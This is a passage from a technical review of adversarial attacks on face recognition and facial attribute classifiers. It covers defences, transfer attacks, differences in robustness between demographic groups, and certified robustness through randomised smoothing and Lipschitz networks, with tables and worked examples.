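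| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Momentum method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (range of 15 models) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.58–0.91 | 0.62–0.98 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 2.05 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.70 | 2.06 |

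JPEG compression gives a large gain under FGSM but almost none under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran for 100 steps. Under BIM and the momentum method, which ran for 20 steps each, the gain is just over half as large as under FGSM.

Random resizing looks much better, at 1.86 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. But this figure may be too favourable, because Yang and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over many random draws, the method Athalye and colleagues used against this kind of defence.

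How much a filter helps also depends on the type of change. In *StyleAT*, filters raised robust accuracy by up to 31.5 points against one attack that edits a face's appearance and by at most 6.0 points against another, even though neither attack was adapted to the filters.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The other six defended models learned from attacked images. Training an ordinary recogniser means choosing parameters w that make the average loss L small over n photographs. Adversarial training makes the average loss small after an attacker has done the most damage possible within the budget:

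min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ is the person it shows, and f_w is the network with parameters w. The loss is high when the network, together with its temporary sorting layer, assigns the photograph to the wrong person. The software alternates between holding w fixed while it searches for a δᵢ that raises the loss on each photograph, and holding the altered photographs fixed while it adjusts w to reduce the loss on them.

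Yang and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255 and used nine attack steps of 1/255. Each network update therefore takes about ten gradient computations instead of one, which makes training far slower.

Dodging the defended models with BIM took a median change of 9.8 to 10.6 steps, about six to nine times as much as dodging the ordinary ones. The defended models' clean accuracy was only 85.0% to 91.3%. The two defended models with IResNet50 and the ArcFace or CosFace loss scored 87.7% and 86.2%, while ordinary models with the same design and loss scored 99.7%. The benchmark lists the training photographs only for the defended models, so different training data might account for part of the gap.

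The usual explanation for the lower accuracy on clean photographs is that adversarial training makes the network ignore useful detail. Suppose a faint skin pattern makes some pixel values six steps brighter in one person's photographs than in another's. An ordinary network can use it to tell the two people apart. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight steps can add the pattern to one face or erase it from the other, so during adversarial training it often indicates the wrong person. The network therefore learns to rely on coarser features, which leaves it with less evidence for identifying people in clean photographs.

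A model with 91.3% accuracy gets 522 of the 6,000 LFW pairs wrong, compared with 18 for the best ordinary models. On these pairs, it also cannot meet the error rates NIST sets for face login, which are a true match rate above 95% and a false match rate of at most one in 10,000. A system that met them would get at least 97.5% of the pairs right, since half of the pairs show the same person. No threshold brought any of the adversarially trained models near that level. Photographs taken under controlled conditions would be easier to match than LFW's news pictures, but the models would still have to improve a great deal to meet NIST's rates.

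Adversarial training also protects less against other attacks than the ℓ∞ figures suggest. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the ℓ2 norm, dodging the adversarially trained models took a median change of 1.43 to 2.38, only about two to four times as much as for a typical undefended model. A pixel budget also doesn't cover every digital attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) retested two of these models with artificially generated faces and found them still vulnerable.

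### Whether the cost has shrunk

Much of the evidence on adversarial training comes from images of things other than faces. The two adversarial training studies that Kilany and Mahfouz list in their survey of face verification defences used handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust object classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and still finds that the robust ones have substantially lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust models had a clean accuracy of 82% to 94% and a robust accuracy of 27% to 64% at an epsilon of 8/255.

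Vision transformers have improved accuracy modestly. In *EasyRobust* (2025), an adversarially trained transformer beat a ResNet50 of similar size by 1.33 points on clean ImageNet photographs and by 4.30 points under attack at 4/255. Gains of that size would recover only a small part of the accuracy the face models lost.

A newer training method for place recognition looks more promising. Like face search, place recognition compares a photograph's embedding with those in a gallery, but it looks for the same location instead of the same person. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) further trains two pretrained models on attacked images. The most robust versions ranked the right place first for 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked photographs, and lost 4.6 and 4.7 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only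 after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points. The method might work for faces too, although place search does not have to meet a strict false match rate.

The hardened face recognisers in *StyleAT* lost almost no clean accuracy. At a false match rate of 1%, they accepted 99.5% of LFW's same-person pairs, one more pair in 216 than before the extra training. But the main results cover edits to a face's appearance, so they do not show how robust these recognisers were to pixel-level perturbations. A buyer who is told that robustness no longer reduces accuracy should ask for the clean and robust true match rates, measured on the same model at the same threshold.

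### What the attacker needs to know

All the median changes above assume full access to the model. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) varied four conditions: the attacker's knowledge, the type of change, the goal (dodging or impersonation), and whether the attacker makes a new perturbation for each photograph or one for a whole batch. It tested five recognisers, both as verification systems and as classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people.

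The table shows the results for PGD at 8/255 against the classifiers. Each range covers the five networks.

| What the attacker knows | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the training photographs nor the network design | 40–87% | 11–23% |
| Training photographs only | 51–92% | 15–32% |
| Network design only | 81–100% | 35–100% |
| Both | 94–100% | 87–100% |

Attackers without inside knowledge could often make the classifier misidentify a face, but could seldom make it identify the face as a particular person they had chosen. Knowing the classifier's design usually helped much more than knowing its training photographs. However, the researchers built each classifier by adding a layer to a publicly available network, so an attacker's copy with the same design probably started from the same public parameters. This is a bigger advantage than knowing the design alone.

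A test on verification systems partly removes this doubt. Two FaceNet models had the same design but different training photographs, and perturbations made on one fooled the other 94% of the time. Among three ArcFace models with the same training photographs but different designs, the rate was about 50%. A vendor that uses a well-known public design therefore gives attackers useful information even if it keeps its training data secret.

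Tong and colleagues conclude that verification systems are more vulnerable than fixed-list classifiers. Their results for attacks with glasses, stickers and face masks support this, but in their pixel-budget attacks without inside knowledge, the classifiers were more vulnerable. PGD succeeded against VGGFace 26% of the time as a verification system and 40% as a classifier. For FaceNet, the rates were 55% and 83%. Each rate comes from 100 photographs, so its margin of error is up to about ten percentage points.

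Transfer results also depend on how the attacker makes the perturbation. Against one ArcFace classifier, perturbations made on a single substitute network without momentum succeeded 35% of the time. Using four networks and momentum raised this to 90% at the same perturbation budget.

With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, a single perturbation shared by a batch of 20 photographs fooled the classifiers on 3% to 21% of them, while perturbations made for individual photographs succeeded at least 94% of the time. Shared patterns on face masks, which had no such per-pixel limit, worked on more than half of the photographs in batches of 20.

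Yang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on services from Microsoft and Tencent. They computed the perturbations on public recognisers, using a version of the momentum method that hides small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks at each step. This keeps the perturbation from depending too heavily on the part of the face that one network uses most. Against Microsoft's service, the attack succeeded 76.7% of the time for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation. Tencent's service resisted the attack better, but the researchers still did not consider it reliable.

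These rates are far above the 3.2% that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured for a transfer attack at 8/255, but they used a different kind of reference image and altered the whole photograph. Both services may also have changed since 2020, so the old rates are weak evidence of the risk of using the services now.

### Testing with ready-made images

A buyer often cannot run a white-box attack, because the vendor will not share the model. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) offers a fixed set of altered images called RobFace. The buyer runs the system on these images and counts the correct answers, without needing gradients or even similarity scores.

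To build the set, Zhang and Sun took 6,000 pairs of photographs and used one recogniser to generate up to about 100 altered versions of each, from nearly harmless to very damaging. They then measured the robust accuracy of five recognisers with PGD. A search program looked for a small selection of altered images on which the five recognisers' scores would follow the PGD results as closely as possible, and favoured images that fooled many recognisers and separated strong ones from weak ones. The final sets have 1,251 to 3,360 images for each type of change.

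For the systems tested, the correlation with PGD was 0.92 for ℓ∞ changes and 0.97 for ℓ2 changes. Across all eight types of change, including glasses and lighting, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. The test took an average of 14 to 167 seconds per system for each type of change, while PGD took between 19 minutes and almost four hours.

Highly correlated scores rise and fall together, but they need not be equal. If PGD gave three systems robust accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the image set gave them 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation would be 1. RobFace can therefore help a buyer rank systems, but its score does not estimate how often an attack would fail.

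The evidence that the ranking holds for new systems is thin. The overall correlations include the five systems that guided the selection, and Zhang and Sun count only three others in the test group. A correlation over three systems can easily be high by chance. When the researchers removed the two extra selection rules in the test with glasses, the correlation was 1.0 for the five systems but −0.83 for the others. The study covered standard recognisers, so it does not show whether the images would rank adversarially trained ones correctly.

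A vendor could also train a system on the published images. The researchers tried this with a recogniser that had got none of the glasses images right, and its score rose to 98%. On a new selection made with a different random seed, it scored 52%. They attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since training on altered images is a form of adversarial training. But the new selection came from the same pool of altered photographs, so some of the gain may be specific to those photographs. To rule this out, a buyer would need images made from photographs the vendor has not seen.

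## Facial attribute classifiers and differences between groups of people

A facial classifier labels one photograph at a time, without a reference image or a match threshold. Testers can therefore measure its robustness on each photograph and then compare the results across groups of people.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. An image's distance to this boundary is its true minimum perturbation, the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label. If a correctly labelled image lies at distance d, every attack with a budget below d fails, and a perfect attack with a budget above d succeeds.

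For a linear classifier with two labels, the distance has an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It outputs one label if s(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. Changing every pixel value by ε in the most harmful direction moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 change of size ε moves it by at most ε‖w‖₂. The score reaches zero when ε equals the distance, so

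ℓ∞ distance = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁

ℓ2 distance = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂

Suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are 3 and −4, and b is 0.9. The score is 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.9 = 0.7. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.7/7 = 0.10 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.7/5 = 0.14. Lowering the first value by 0.10 and raising the second by 0.10 brings the score to zero. The formulas ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, so the true distance may be larger than they give, but not smaller.

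With more than two labels, testers calculate the distance to the boundary with each rival label and take the smallest. In a deep network the boundary is curved, and no formula gives the exact distance. Testers can estimate it roughly by treating the network as linear near the image and dividing the score by the length of its gradient. They can also run an attack, which gives an upper bound on the distance.

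### How one figure can hide a gap

Suppose a test set has 800 photographs of people in group A and 200 of people in group B. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the clean photographs in each group, but group B's photographs tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

| ε | Group A | Group B | Overall robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 1/255 | 85% | 60% | 80% | 25 points |
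| 2/255 | 70% | 20% | 60% | 50 points |
| 4/255 | 20% | 5% | 17% | 15 points |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

At 2/255, the overall figure of 60% is close to group A's 70% because most of the photographs are of group A. It does not reveal that the classifier fails on four out of five photographs of group B. The gap also depends on the perturbation budget. A fairness audit on clean images would find no gap, and neither would a robustness test at 8/255, where the attack always succeeds. Testers therefore need a separate robustness curve for each group.

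Comparisons between groups also need enough photographs of the smaller group. Group B's rate of 20% has a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points with 200 photographs, but ±17.5 with 20.

### Age classifiers on two face datasets

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured such gaps in classifiers that estimate a person's age group. They used two collections of face photographs. UTKFace is labeled with age, sex and race, and they divided its ages into five groups. Adience is labeled with sex and eight age groups. They stress that estimating age from a face is a flawed task with ethical problems, and that they chose it only to demonstrate the measurement.

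For each group P, they plotted a robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy, and compared the area under it with the area for everyone else:

σ(P) = (area for P − area for the rest) / area for the rest

A negative σ means the group is less robust. σ depends on clean accuracy as well as distance to the boundary. Suppose every correctly labelled photograph lies 0.4 from the boundary, but the classifier correctly labels 60% of group P and 80% of the rest. The areas are 0.24 and 0.32, so σ is −25%, even though the correctly labelled photographs in both groups are equally hard to attack. This matters here because the deep networks' accuracy was only 66% to 71% on UTKFace and 46% to 51% on Adience.

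A σ of zero does not guarantee equal robustness either. If all of one group's photographs lie 3 units from the boundary, while half of another group's lie at 1 and half at 5, the areas are equal. But at a budget of 2, half of the second group's photographs fail and none of the first group's do. At a budget of 4, all of the first group's photographs fail, compared with half of the second group's.

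Nanda and colleagues began with linear classifiers, for which they could calculate exact ℓ2 distances to the decision boundary. On UTKFace, photographs of Black people were closer to the boundary than photographs of other people, but there was no such difference for women. On Adience, the difference between the sexes was small.

They then tested deep networks with two attacks and with randomised smoothing. Smoothing averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image and gives a lower bound on the distance for this averaged classifier. In the smoothing results for UTKFace, every network was less robust for Black people and people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for Asian people and children up to 15. Results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks. The size of the differences varied widely, even where the networks agreed on the direction.

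The consistent results suggest that the photographs themselves account for part of the gap. For age groups, part of the reason may be that children have only one neighboring age group, while people aged 40 to 60 have two. The race comparison does not hold age constant, so if one race's photographs included more children, that group would look more robust for this reason alone. *Review of Demographic Fairness* (2025), which covers face recognition, points out that a comparison is fair only if the groups differ only in the attribute of interest.

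Training also contributes to the differences between groups. Networks first trained on general photographs already showed these differences after one pass through the face data, whereas a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage. Nanda and colleagues also added a penalty for unequal distances during training, using the linear estimate of distance, which reduced the differences by race on UTKFace.

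The measurement method can change which group looks worse off. On the linear classifiers, the researchers compared the estimated direction of the difference with the exact direction for 151 groups of images, most of them object categories. Each attack gave the right direction for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time. On the deep networks for UTKFace, smoothing and the attacks agreed on the direction about 73% of the time. A small gap found with one method is therefore weak evidence that one group is worse off.

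### Whether equal error rates make a classifier easier to attack

Developers sometimes train a classifier to make errors equally often in every group. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that this can move the decision boundary closer to the data on average, which makes attacks easier.

Their proof concerns a very simple case in which each person has a single measurement instead of a photograph, and the classifier can only choose a cut-off θ. The two groups are equally large, and their measurements follow bell curves, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with a larger standard deviation K. The classifier has to tell the two groups apart, so each person's group is also their correct label.

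Error rates are equal when the cut-off is the same number of standard deviations from both means, μ₁ and μ₂:

(θ − μ₁) / 1 = (μ₂ − θ) / K, which gives θ = μ₁ + (μ₂ − μ₁) / (K + 1)

Suppose the means are −1 and 1, and K is 3. A cut-off of −0.50 makes the errors equal, but the most accurate cut-off is 0.49, where the two curves cross. The table compares the two cut-offs when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2.

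| Cut-off | Errors, narrow group | Errors, wide group | Overall errors | Overall errors under attack | Average distance to cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (0.49) | 6.8% | 43.3% | 25.0% | 27.9% | 1.99 |
| Equal errors (−0.50) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 35.7% | 1.79 |

Equalising the error rates moves the cut-off into the dense part of the narrow group, so the average distance to the cut-off falls and more people lie within the attacker's reach. The attack then raises the error rate by 4.9 percentage points instead of 2.8. But the fairer cut-off is less accurate even without an attack, which accounts for most of the 7.8-point difference under attack. The attack also makes the error rates unequal again, at 38.2% for the narrow group and 33.2% for the wide one.

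Tran and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for any K above 1, up to a limit that depends on the budget and the distance between the means. If the groups were equally spread out, the most accurate cut-off would give equal errors and the conflict would disappear. The conflict also depends on the classifier having only one cut-off to move. A deep network might learn better features for the group with more errors without doing worse on the other.

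Their experiments with deep networks partly support the argument. They trained networks to sort UTKFace photographs by ethnicity or by age, with a penalty for unequal losses between groups. As they strengthened the penalty, the groups' error rates became more alike, overall errors on clean images rose, and the estimated average distance fell sharply. Boundary errors, where an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, were up to 9% higher than without the penalty.

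The distance estimate is weak evidence, however. For each image, the researchers took the gap between the network's two highest label probabilities, which measures confidence. A network can become less confident without its boundary moving, for example if someone rescales its scores. The boundary errors are more direct evidence, but they come mainly from a version of FGSM with a random start. The researchers also found that a training loss with an upper limit partly fixes the problem, because it stops badly misclassified images from pulling the boundary so far towards the other group. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 under the more cautious title *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*.

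A newer experiment, on census data rather than faces, found that fairness and robustness can improve together. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They combined adversarial training with a limit on the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. The results below are for a linear classifier. The attack could change numerical entries, such as age or working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

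| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap between men and women, clean | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Adversarial, with limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 points | 9.2 points |

The limit halved the gap but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points, though the classifier was still more accurate under attack than one trained in the ordinary way. The attack reversed 1.9% of correct answers with the limit and 2.4% without it, so the limit did not make them easier to overturn. This does not contradict the proof by Tran and colleagues, which concerns equal error rates rather than equal shares of positive predictions, but it shows that fairness does not always increase vulnerability.

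As a side effect, the limit reversed a gap between men and women. Under attack, a small neural network trained with adversarial training alone correctly identified male high earners 9.9 percentage points more often than female ones. With the limit added, it correctly identified female high earners 9.8 points more often than male ones. An audit that checked only the measure the developers had optimised would have missed this reversal.

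### Classifiers with a fixed list of people

A closed-list identity classifier has a boundary between every pair of people on its list. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, trained such classifiers on 530 celebrities from FaceScrub and 1,000 from CelebA. For one network design, Inception-v3, adversarial training at ε = 0.031 lowered clean accuracy from 96.9% to 93.3% on FaceScrub and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA. The CelebA drop may overstate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary CelebA network was first trained on FaceScrub and they do not say whether the adversarially trained one was too.

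The researchers used those networks only to judge the results of another experiment. They also measured the accuracy of the studied classifiers under AutoAttack. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 network on FaceScrub.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 85.3% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
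| Adversarial, ε = 0.031 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 84.8% | 12.8% |

Training at 0.031 lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points, yet accuracy at that budget was still only 12.8%. Training at 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and gave better results at both smaller budgets. However, a budget of 0.0025 is less than one brightness step on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so an ordinary image file cannot store a change that small. On CelebA, training the same design at 0.01 lowered clean accuracy much more, from 84.5% to 74.8%.

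Adversarial training may also expose the people a classifier has learned to recognise. Smith and colleagues used full access to each classifier to reconstruct those people's faces, then tested whether a separate network could identify them. An adversarially trained identification network recognised 90.1% of the reconstructions from the classifier adversarially trained at an epsilon of 0.031, compared with 46.3% from the ordinary classifier. With an ordinary identification network, the figures were 43.0% and 82.3% respectively, so both the size and the direction of the effect depend on which network identifies the faces.

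Robustness can also vary between individuals on the list. In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) attacked adversarially trained classifiers of ten celebrities by changing the pixels inside a pair of glasses, which is not a pixel-budget attack. Some people were much easier to misidentify than others. Wrong answers also clustered on certain names, which puts those people at greater risk of impersonation. Najjar and colleagues argue that equal robustness for everyone may be impossible when a list includes siblings, because some pairs of faces are more alike than others. They instead trained the classifier so that attacks make it mistake person A for person B about as often as B for A. On a list with two sisters, this narrowed the gap between the most and least robust person by 41% to 51% compared with two earlier methods.

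### Differences between groups in face recognition

There is less evidence on recognisers. Najjar and colleagues cite a study by Rosenberg and colleagues in which bounded perturbations meant to protect people's privacy worked less well for minority groups. The recognisers were therefore more robust to dodging by members of those groups, which puts members who want to avoid being tracked at a disadvantage. Whether low robustness harms a group depends on who perturbs the image and why.

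The match threshold is one possible explanation. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and pairs of different people score 0.10 on average in group A but 0.20 in group B. On average, an impersonator has to raise the score by 0.30 in group A but only 0.20 in group B. If same-person pairs also score higher in group B, dogding is harder in that group. A single threshold can therefore make members of one group easier to impersonate and make it harder for them to avoid recognition, even if the perturbation changes everyone's score by the same amount.

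AI4Europe's *Subgroup-Robustness* describes a recent study that considers age and sex together, using variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The researchers found that older women were among the groups most prone to misclassification after adversarial changes, and examined scarce training data as a possible cause. A test that reported results only by age or only by sex could miss this weakness.

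Testers of a verification system should report its results separately for each group. The impersonation test should include pairs of people from the same group, since an attacker can choose a target who already looks like them.

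## What can be guaranteed instead of estimated

An attack can show that a system fails at a certain budget, but not that it is safe at a smaller one. Certification proves mathematically that no change below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the system's answer for a given image.

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on one image with a change of size 0.9, and a certificate guarantees that no change smaller than 0.5 can. The true minimum perturbation is then between 0.5 and 0.9. Testers can bound the result for a whole test set in the same way. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. If certified accuracy is 35% and accuracy under attack at that budget is 60%, true robust accuracy is between the two.

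Software can in principle find the exact radius, but only for small networks. The certification tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Practical methods therefore prove a radius that may be much smaller than the true one.

### Adding noise and counting the answers

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one, whose answer is the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that is now standard. The procedure for one image is:

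1. Make noisy copies by adding a random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify a small batch of copies and note the most common label.
3. Classify a much larger batch of new copies and count how often that label appears.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the label's true probability that allows for sampling error.
5. If p is above 0.5, output the label with an ℓ2 certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

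Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.90 and 2.33 for 0.99.

Suppose a colour image has 112 × 112 pixels and the noise has σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, then p, the lower bound on that label's probability, is about 0.99 at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker can reach this ℓ2 distance by changing each of the 37,632 pixel values by 0.76/255, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ budget is less than one brightness step.

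| Lower bound p | Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.08/255 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.42/255 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.76/255 |
| 0.9993 (all 10,000 copies agree) | 0.80 | 1.05/255 |

The last row gives the largest radius that can be proved with 10,000 copies at this noise level. Using 100,000 copies would raise it only to about 0.95.

The guarantee is more useful against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack typically needed a change of 0.41 to 0.65, converted to the same units, to make Yang and colleagues' undefended recognisers reject a matching pair, and a radius of 0.58 falls within that range. Against their adversarially trained models, the attack typically needed 1.1 to 1.8. Both ranges are upper bounds on the smallest change that would work.

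### Why the noise gives a guarantee

Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the clouds before and after the attack overlap heavily, so most of the copies' labels cannot change.

To turn this into a proof, Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier would lose the most votes, given that it assigned the leading label to a share p of the original copies. The worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After the attack, its share of votes for the leading label is

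Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.25 cuts the share to 91%, and one of size 0.50 cuts it to 63%. At 0.58 it reaches 50%, and the label may change. Any real classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case classifier fails just beyond the certified radius. A particular network may be much more robust than its certificate, but showing this requires more information about the network.

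Smoothing lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each pixel value by tens of brightness steps, and its ℓ2 norm on a 112 × 112 image is about 48, more than 80 times the certified radius of 0.58. Cohen and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
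|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

They also point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. The small crops that face recognisers use tolerate less.

### Smoothing an embedding

Smoothing applies directly to a facial attribute classifier, but a face recogniser outputs an embedding, so there are no labels to count. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead. They prove that if every embedding has length one, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance d moves the average embedding by at most L × d, where

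L = √(2 / (πσ²))

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. With σ = 0.25, L is about 3.19.

Pautov and colleagues apply this to classifiers that learn a new category from a few examples. The classifier averages the examples' embeddings into a prototype for each category and assigns a new image to the nearest one. If g is the image's average embedding, c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ the next nearest, the distance from g to the boundary between them is

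γ = (‖c₂ − g‖₂² − ‖c₁ − g‖₂²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖₂)

and the certified radius is γ / L. The paper prints this formula with the whole distance between the prototypes squared in the denominator, which overstates γ when the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

The same reasoning works for face verification with a threshold on distance. Suppose the average embedding is 0.90 from the reference, and the system accepts distances up to 1.10. To cause a rejection, an attacker must move the embedding by at least 0.20, which requires an image change of at least 0.20 / 3.19, or 0.063. Even a perfect match, at distance 0, would have a certified radius of only 0.34. Raising σ to 1.0 would quadruple both radii if the distances stayed the same, but it would also quadruple the noise the recogniser has to handle.

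Pautov and colleagues tested the method on birds and everyday objects, not faces. Certifying one bird photograph took an average of 0.04 seconds with the number of noisy copies set to 1,000, and 4.7 seconds with it set to 100,000. These tests used a small network on a data-centre graphics processor. A large recogniser at a busy gate would need far more computation.

### Limiting how much the network can magnify a change

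A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no noisy copies. For a classifier whose highest two scores are s₁ and s₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 × L)

The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest at the same time. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L is 1, the radius is 0.57. The network computes these scores anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

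It is hard to find a small L. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the example to 0.0006. Zhang and Sun say that formal analysis of existing face recognisers, such as measuring their Lipschitz constants, is extremely time-consuming.

Developers can instead build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose layers never magnify a change, so L is at most 1. The network also needs special training to produce large gaps between scores, since a tiny gap gives a tiny radius.

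A large gap between a classifier's scores is not evidence of robustness if its Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one small object photograph. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's gap fell much more slowly, and its certified radius was 0.24.

For face recognition, the certificate has to account for the rescaling of embeddings to length one. Let z be the probe's embedding before rescaling, θ its angle to the reference embedding and θ_τ the largest angle that the system accepts. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, an image change of size r moves z by at most r. To turn z through an angle a of less than 90°, an attacker must move it by at least ‖z‖₂ × sin(a). An accepted pair therefore stays accepted for every change smaller than

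r = ‖z‖₂ × sin(θ_τ − θ)

Suppose the pair has a cosine similarity of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.40. The angles are 53.1° and 66.4°, a difference of 13.3°, so the radius is 0.23 if z has length 1 and 2.3 if it has length 10. So two recognisers with identical similarity scores can have very different guarantees.

### Certified face recognisers

*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves that the 1-Lipschitz condition is enough to certify a face verification system, including for people not in its training data. It also finds that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before rescaling, as in the formula above.

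Applying a training method for certified robustness to typical face recognition systems produced very small certified radii, probably because the embeddings were too short. Ordinary face recognition training optimizes the direction of embeddings and discards their length, so the network doesn't learn to make them long. Paik and colleagues developed a different training method that gives larger radii, and describe their implementation as a proof of concept.

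A certified recogniser could also check its own decisions while in use, by accepting a probe only if the match has a certified radius of at least, say, 0.58. This would block any attacker who starts with a photograph below the ordinary match threshold and changes it by less than 0.58. If the altered photograph had the required radius, every image within 0.58 of it would match, including the original, which did not. The rule works like a stricter threshold. For an embedding of length 10, it raises the required similarity from 0.40 to about 0.45, so the system would also reject more genuine users. The rule does not stop an attacker whose unaltered photograph already scores between 0.40 and 0.45, since a small change could lift it above the stricter threshold.

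The word "Lipschitz" in a product description does not by itself imply a guarantee. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove that if a network has Lipschitz constant L, a decision that withstands any embedding change up to ε also withstands any image change up to ε/L. But they train the network to respect L only at random noisy points around the training images. Because an attacker might find a point that the sampling missed, they call the resulting robustness empirical rather than certified.

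### A large gap between attacks and guarantees

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) used both attacks and certificates on three public recognisers. The perturbations changed the settings of an image generator that control pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, rather than changing pixels separately. Pérez and colleagues chose the limits by eye so that the face would still look like the same person. The recognisers had to pick the right person from 100,000 generated identities.

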